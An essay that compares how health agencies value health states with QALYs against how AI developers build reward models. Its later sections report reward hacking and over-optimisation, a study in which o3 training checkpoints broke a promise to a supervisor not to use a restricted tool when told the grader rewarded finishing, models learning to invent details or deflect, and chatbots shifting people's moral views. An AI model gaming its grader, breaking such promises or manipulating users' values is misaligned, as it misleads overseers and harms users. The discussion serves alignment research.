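Suppose two people need the same life-saving treatment, which costs £280,000 per person and gives each ten more years. One will be in full health. The other has a lifelong disability that the treatment will not change, and the public values that state at 0.7. The treatment costs £28,000 per QALY for the first person and £40,000 for the second, so only the first person's treatment falls within NICE's normal range. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in the 1980s, because someone who already has a disability then also has a weaker claim to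 be kept alive.

Defenders of QALYs reply that agencies assess treatments for whole groups of patients and do not choose between individuals. If NICE approves a cancer drug, a wheelchair user with that cancer can have it too. This reply works when the disability is unrelated to the condition being treated, but not when the condition causes it. If a drug extends patients' lives without removing the disability, the low value given to life with that disability reduces the drug's estimated benefit for all of them.

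Another reply is that the low value also helps disabled people, because it makes treating their disability count for more. If a state has value v, extending life by a year in that state gains v, and curing someone of it for a year gains 1 − v. Raising one therefore lowers the other. Setting v at 1 would make every life equally worth extending but give treating the disability no value. Using disabled people's own values would move v closer to 1, but the conflict would remain.

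Analysts can avoid this objection by reporting more than one measure. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research group, reports a second measure that gives every added year of life the same value, whoever lives it. But this measure treats a drug that adds five years in severe pain the same as one that adds five comfortable years.

US law reflects the objection more than British practice does. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration care for people on low incomes, partly because the plan drew on a public survey that might have reflected prejudice about disability. Later laws set narrower limits:

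- The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids the health department to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare, the programme for older and some disabled people, covers or pays.
- The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars Medicare's price negotiators from using research in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.
- A health department rule that took effect in July 2024 covers organisations receiving its funds. They may not use a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability to deny people care or give them unequal access to it.

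None of these stops researchers from calculating QALYs. The House of Representatives passed a broader ban for federal health programmes in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

QALYs may still affect American prices indirectly, because in 2025 the US government began pressing drug companies to match the prices they charge in other rich countries. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) examined 19 countries listed by the agency that runs Medicare. QALYs have a formal role in 15 of them and can have an informal one in the other four.

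### Hausman's critique and the defence from authority

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questions whether health states should be valued by anyone's preferences. In Hausman's view, people usually prefer something because they judge it to be better, so a preference is good evidence of value only if the judgement behind it is good. The judgements in a valuation survey are hasty and poorly informed. Respondents in the American study described earlier spent less than a minute on a typical task, and most people have never experienced the health states they value. Averaging more answers doesn't help if everyone lacks the same knowledge.

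Hausman wants health agencies to assess directly how much a condition limits people's activities and makes them suffer, and to defend the resulting values in public. *Health and happiness research topics* credits Hausman with perhaps the strongest case for judging treatments by their effect on health instead of wellbeing. Judging them by health would also deal with adaptation, because curing a disability could be valuable even for someone who had become as happy with it as without it. But someone would still have to decide how much pain is as bad as being unable to walk, and a patient refused treatment could question that person's right to decide.

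One argument for using the public's values is that a value set can be legitimate without being correct. People disagree about how bad illnesses are, a health service needs one set of numbers, and asking a fair sample of the public gives nobody special power. We accept election results for similar reasons, even when we think the voters were wrong. *Health and happiness research topics* makes a related point, that the legitimacy of institutions may depend partly on whether they consider the views of the public they serve.

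A fair procedure can justify a decision without making it right, but only if the procedure also has some tendency to produce sensible answers. A lottery would be fair, yet nobody would let one set the value of severe pain. Hausman's complaint about uninformed respondents therefore still matters. The comparison with elections is also weak, because voters know they are choosing a government, whereas survey respondents answer questions about their own lives, and most of the public is never surveyed.

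### Fair procedures and preference matching in AI

In a 2020 paper on AI and values, the philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly argued that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into a machine. Gabriel's reason was that people would reasonably object to having someone else's beliefs imposed on them. The paper discussed three ways to find fair principles: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and combining people's views by voting or a similar method.

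Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a view closer to Hausman's in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system trained only to satisfy preferences misses those reasons and values. Combined preferences may therefore be a poor guide to people's welfare or to what is morally acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that developers confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A labeller might find one answer more honest and still prefer the other because it is kinder, but a dataset that records only the choice omits both the judgement about honesty and the reason for the choice.

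One proposed alternative to aligning AI with preferences is to align each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Such standards could justify having a medical system tell patients unwelcome truths even if most users preferred reassurance. But standards conflict, and people disagree about how much honesty to give up for kindness. Someone still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. Preferences therefore seem hard to do without, though they may work better as evidence for setting standards than as the target.

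### What could make an aggregate reward legitimate

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a governance problem and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A developer could give several reasons for imposing one reward on everyone, and health valuation provides some evidence about each.

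The most obvious consideration is representation, which answers the complaint that a few people chose for everyone else. Without it, a survey can leave out whole groups, as the Philippine survey did when it excluded people with disabilities. But England's 2018 value set had a broad sample and still failed because the interviews were poor. Representation also depends on who counts as affected. Health surveys sample a whole country because anyone may fall ill, whereas a sample of an AI system's users would leave out others the system can harm.

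Informed answers are harder to achieve. The Washington Panel wanted values from "fully informed members of the community", and no national value set has come close to that standard. Health agencies use the value sets anyway, so in practice they settle for respondents who understand the task. That seems a reasonable minimum for AI rewards too, because full information is probably impossible and someone who misunderstands a question has not expressed a view on it.

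Publishing the reasons for a decision matters most to the people who lose out from it. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin argued in the 1990s that people who disagree about rationing can still accept a decision if the reasons for it are public and relevant, if they can appeal, and if someone enforces these conditions. NICE publishes its reasoning and, in its equality assessment, named groups that the new values might harm. Its published record is incomplete because drug companies' discounts are confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they want their models to follow, but those documents don't show how much weight different people's judgements had in the final reward.

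A right of challenge lets outsiders test those reasons. Companies and patient groups that take part in a NICE appraisal can appeal if they think NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion. They can also go to court. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had treated the drug company Eisai unfairly by giving it only a read-only copy of the economic model used to assess its Alzheimer's drug. This right favours organisations that can afford lawyers, and an appeal against one recommendation is a poor way to contest a whole value set. People affected by AI often have less recourse. Users can register displeasure with a thumbs-down button, but nobody has to reply. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the system.

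An accountable adopter can refuse a value set and has to answer for using it. Having one did the most to protect the public in England, where the health department ordered an audit and NICE then rejected an already published value set. NICE answers to ministers and the courts, and ministers answer to voters. A company that trains an AI system answers mainly to its owners and customers. Customers who dislike the reward can switch to another system, but people harmed by someone else's use of the system cannot.

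## Differences between valuing health and training an AI

Lessons from health valuation apply to AI only where a reward works like a value set. The two differ most in what the numbers describe, how institutions use them, whether people's preferences stay the same, and whether the questions involve trade-offs.

### A closed list and an open one

The EQ-5D's fixed description makes a value set easy to check. If the formula is additive, an analyst can check 20 steps, four on each of the five dimensions, to confirm that worse health never scores higher. Nobody can do that for a reward model, because there is no list of everything a language model might write or of the effects on its readers.

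But a short list leaves things out. *Health and happiness research topics* cites a comparison of six health questionnaires in which the EQ-5D-5L explained the least variation in subjective wellbeing, about 25%. *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research includes a survey of 23,610 people in five English-speaking countries, in which a quarter of respondents had no problems on any EQ-5D dimension. Their EQ-5D answers are identical whether they are lonely or contented.

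*Extending the EQ-5D* argues for four extra dimensions covering psychological and social life. EuroQol also has a broader questionnaire, the EQ-HWB. *EQ Health and Wellbeing EQ-HWB* lists its 25 questions, on topics such as memory, loneliness and feeling in control, and describes a nine-question version. Even the short version has almost two million states (five to the ninth power). An additive value set for it needs 36 decrements, compared with 20 for the EQ-5D, and modelling interactions between every pair of problems would take another 576 numbers, compared with 160.

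A health service can defend a narrow measure by arguing that other public services deal with loneliness, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't make that argument, because people use the assistant for schoolwork, politics and personal advice as well as health.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because patients' lives are as open-ended as an AI system's outputs. With the EQ-5D, each patient sums up their health in five answers. A developer could likewise score any output on a few fixed dimensions, such as accuracy and respect for privacy. This would make the weights easy to inspect, but someone would still have to judge how accurate each output was, and the dimensions would miss some of what matters.

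*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such omissions become harmful. In one of its examples, a recommendation feed has four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community wellbeing. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the scores start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16, and can't fall below zero. Their squares add up to 80, so the system can first raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without lowering the other two, which takes the total to 19.5. After that, it can raise them only by lowering variety and wellbeing. It ends at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

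*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) reports Neth's objection that a simplified reward may still cover everything people care about. The paper's results suggest that full coverage is not enough. In its example of a railway junction with four possible settings, a reward rates three correctly but rates the fourth, which causes a crash, as the best. The example shows that a mostly accurate reward can be disastrous, but not that training is likely to produce one.

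One badly overrated state would do less damage in a value set than in an AI's reward. It would distort the ICERs of some treatments, but nobody would try to put the whole population into that state.

### Advice to a committee and a target for training

A NICE committee can depart from an ICER, whereas training pushes a model directly towards whatever scores well. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what can go wrong. A model gives one of three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only the worst answer has. The feature might be an apology, which one reward model accidentally learned to score highly (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, 2026). The three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. The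 table uses the same idealised calculation as before, where a higher β means harder training.

| β | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. But with harder training, the AI finds the rare answer that the reward gets wrong. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

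Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in early language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then had a small reward model pick the best of *n* answers. The true score followed

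d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones, and a and b are constants. The true score peaks at d = a/2b, and by d = a/b the whole gain has gone. If the small models' errors had been independent and normally distributed, harder selection would have brought smaller gains than expected but no decline. The decline therefore suggests more serious errors, such as ones concentrated in unusual answers.

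More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Once K exceeds log M, further training adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their results well, although log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, and a large model again stood in for people. Even a developer with an excellent survey would have to limit how hard it trained on the results. Collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model also slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with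 each round.

A model can over-optimise a reward without representing the reward process. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the more worrying possibility that a model infers what its grader rewards and does that instead of what its users or developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training and trained two copies of each, using a different set of invented documents for each copy. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the second, these roles were reversed. If a model ignores the grader, the first copy should be no more likely than the second to finish the task by any means.

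In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used. Both kinds of documents also made the early version more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. But the gap between the two percentages grew during training, which is good evidence that training made the model more responsive to the grader.

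Even with a reward based on a flawless public survey, a model could follow the public's values because it expects a grader to check. Its high scores would then be weak evidence of how it will behave when it expects no check.

Drug companies also have a reason to aim for good results on the official measure. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study in its review reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's statin. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* cites a review of 8,192 studies of many treatments, in which 78.7% of industry-sponsored analyses and 65.4% of other analyses found a cost below $50,000 per QALY. Part of that gap may arise without bias, because companies will tend to pay for studies of products they expect to do well.

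A company can influence the choice of comparison drug and the assumptions in the economic model, but it presents one case at a time to people who know it has an interest in the result. During training, an AI model produces enormous numbers of answers, most of which nobody reads, and the training process reinforces the ones that score well.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applies the economics of regulation to this problem. Each reward model in its experiments rewarded some signal it could not verify. With one, the language model learned to invent specific details, and with another it learned to deflect questions. Frequent, mild random audits improved the quality of answers, as rated by a judge, while rare, severe audits with the same expected penalty barely changed it. Penalising length, or combining reward models from different families, gave worse results than no audit. A developer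 with a limited budget for careful checks should therefore probably spread them through training instead of saving them for the end.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results instead. The theorem does not describe ordinary training, because developers can revise their goals, but it does support having some check on optimisation. One such check is a committee that can refuse an absurd recommendation, and a weaker one is OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o episode, to let bad behaviour block a launch.

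### Preferences that the system can change

When NICE adopts a value set, the decision hardly changes how the public feels about pain. AI systems, however, could influence the judgements used to train their successors, because they talk every day with people who may provide those judgements.

Suppose someone would rate balanced news summaries 6 out of 10 each month and partisan ones 5. After a month of partisan summaries, however, they would rate those 8. Over a year, the ratings would total 72 for balanced summaries and 93 for partisan ones. A system trained to maximise the year's ratings would therefore choose partisan summaries and change the person's taste, although the person would reject that plan today. A system trained to maximise only the next month's rating would choose balanced summaries.

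*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this problem formally and finds that shorter horizons can help only partially. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots can change people's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 with complete data on ratings it had tried to raise, the average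 of those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided the moral question.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of the change may have happened without it. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle, at about 5.4. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also instructed the chatbot to persuade, so the result shows that a chatbot can shift ratings but doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary assistant.

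Warnings may offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen participants read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, including the questions researchers ask to measure them, and that developers should therefore govern how AI systems change preferences as well as how they satisfy them. Health valuation interviews can also shape preferences, but each interview happens once, and the interviewer gains nothing from a particular answer.

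Repeating a survey every few years, as the Danish researchers did, would reveal a change in opinion but not its cause. A developer could test whether its system was the cause by randomly giving some users a different version, then comparing the groups' views on questions outside the training data. If the views diverged, that would be evidence that the system had changed them. The developer would still need to decide whether the change was bad, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

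### When trading off is the wrong model

A limited budget forces a health service to weigh pain against immobility, but many questions about AI behaviour do not require such a trade-off. If 60% of people prefer a false answer about vaccines, a reward fitted to their choices favours the false answer, even if the sample is representative. Or suppose publishing a private photograph harms one person by 1,000 points and amuses each viewer by one point. A reward that adds up points favours publication once there are 1,001 viewers, but most people would say that the viewers' amusement should not count against the right to privacy at all.

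A single score also leaves out the reasons behind political disagreements. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one group that ranks free speech above content moderation and another that ranks it below. Each side has reasons, such as the search for truth or the protection of people's dignity. People can debate these reasons and sometimes reach a compromise, but an average of the rankings only reflects how many people are on each side and perhaps how strongly they feel.

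Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects to using any single objective for high-stakes decisions about lives, and names the QALY as an example. Ethicists have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy all of several principles that most people find compelling. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't avoid the contradiction. But these theorems mainly concern how many people should exist, a question NICE seldom faces when it compares treatments for existing patients, so they are a weaker objection to QALYs than Eckersley suggests.

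Eckersley's proposed solution is more widely useful. A system could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable instead of forcing them into an order. It could then ask a person to decide or look for an option that is clearly better than both. Doing this often would be slow.

Constraints are a simpler alternative. A developer can rule out publishing private photographs before any scoring begins, so no number of amused viewers can outweigh the harm. But constraints need exceptions, they can conflict, and a model trained to detect violations can be fooled just as a reward model can. People who write rules about actions must also know in advance which actions are acceptable. Marklund and colleagues point out that a goal defined by outcomes, such as curing cancer, can reward methods nobody has thought of.

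Written principles can include reasons, which makes them better suited to political questions. Edelman and colleagues doubt that text alone is enough, because vague principles can fail in new situations, as when automated moderators ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. Their proposal to represent values in a more structured form is still mostly theoretical. In practice, developers often use another model to score outputs against the principles, which again reduces the evaluation to a single number.

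A developer could also keep separate scores and leave the final decision to people. Suppose three candidate models score 90, 88 and 85 for accuracy and 70, 80 and 65 for fairness. The third scores lowest on both, so a panel can reject it without agreeing on any weights. The panel has to use its judgement to choose between the other two, and it can explain its choice publicly. People can't do this for every answer during training, but they can do it before a release. The most workable arrangement probably combines constraints for a few rights, a single reward for everyday quality, and separate scores for the release decision.

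### Which lessons survive

Surveys can't cover every case in an open-ended task the way a value set covers every health state in its classification system, but developers can still use fixed, published dimensions for the behaviour they most need to audit. Careful surveys are more important when an AI is optimised directly on their results, because training exploits errors that a committee might notice. For the same reason, even a good survey needs to be combined with limits on training, checks during training and someone with the power to refuse the result.

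Repeated surveys remain useful when AI can change people's preferences, as long as the developer also compares groups who used different systems. Health economists' trade-off methods suit contested questions of degree, such as how cautious or detailed an answer should be, but they are a poor way to settle facts or basic rights. Representative sampling is useful more widely, because a cross-section of the public can help write and review the rules even for questions that shouldn't be settled by averaging people's preferences.
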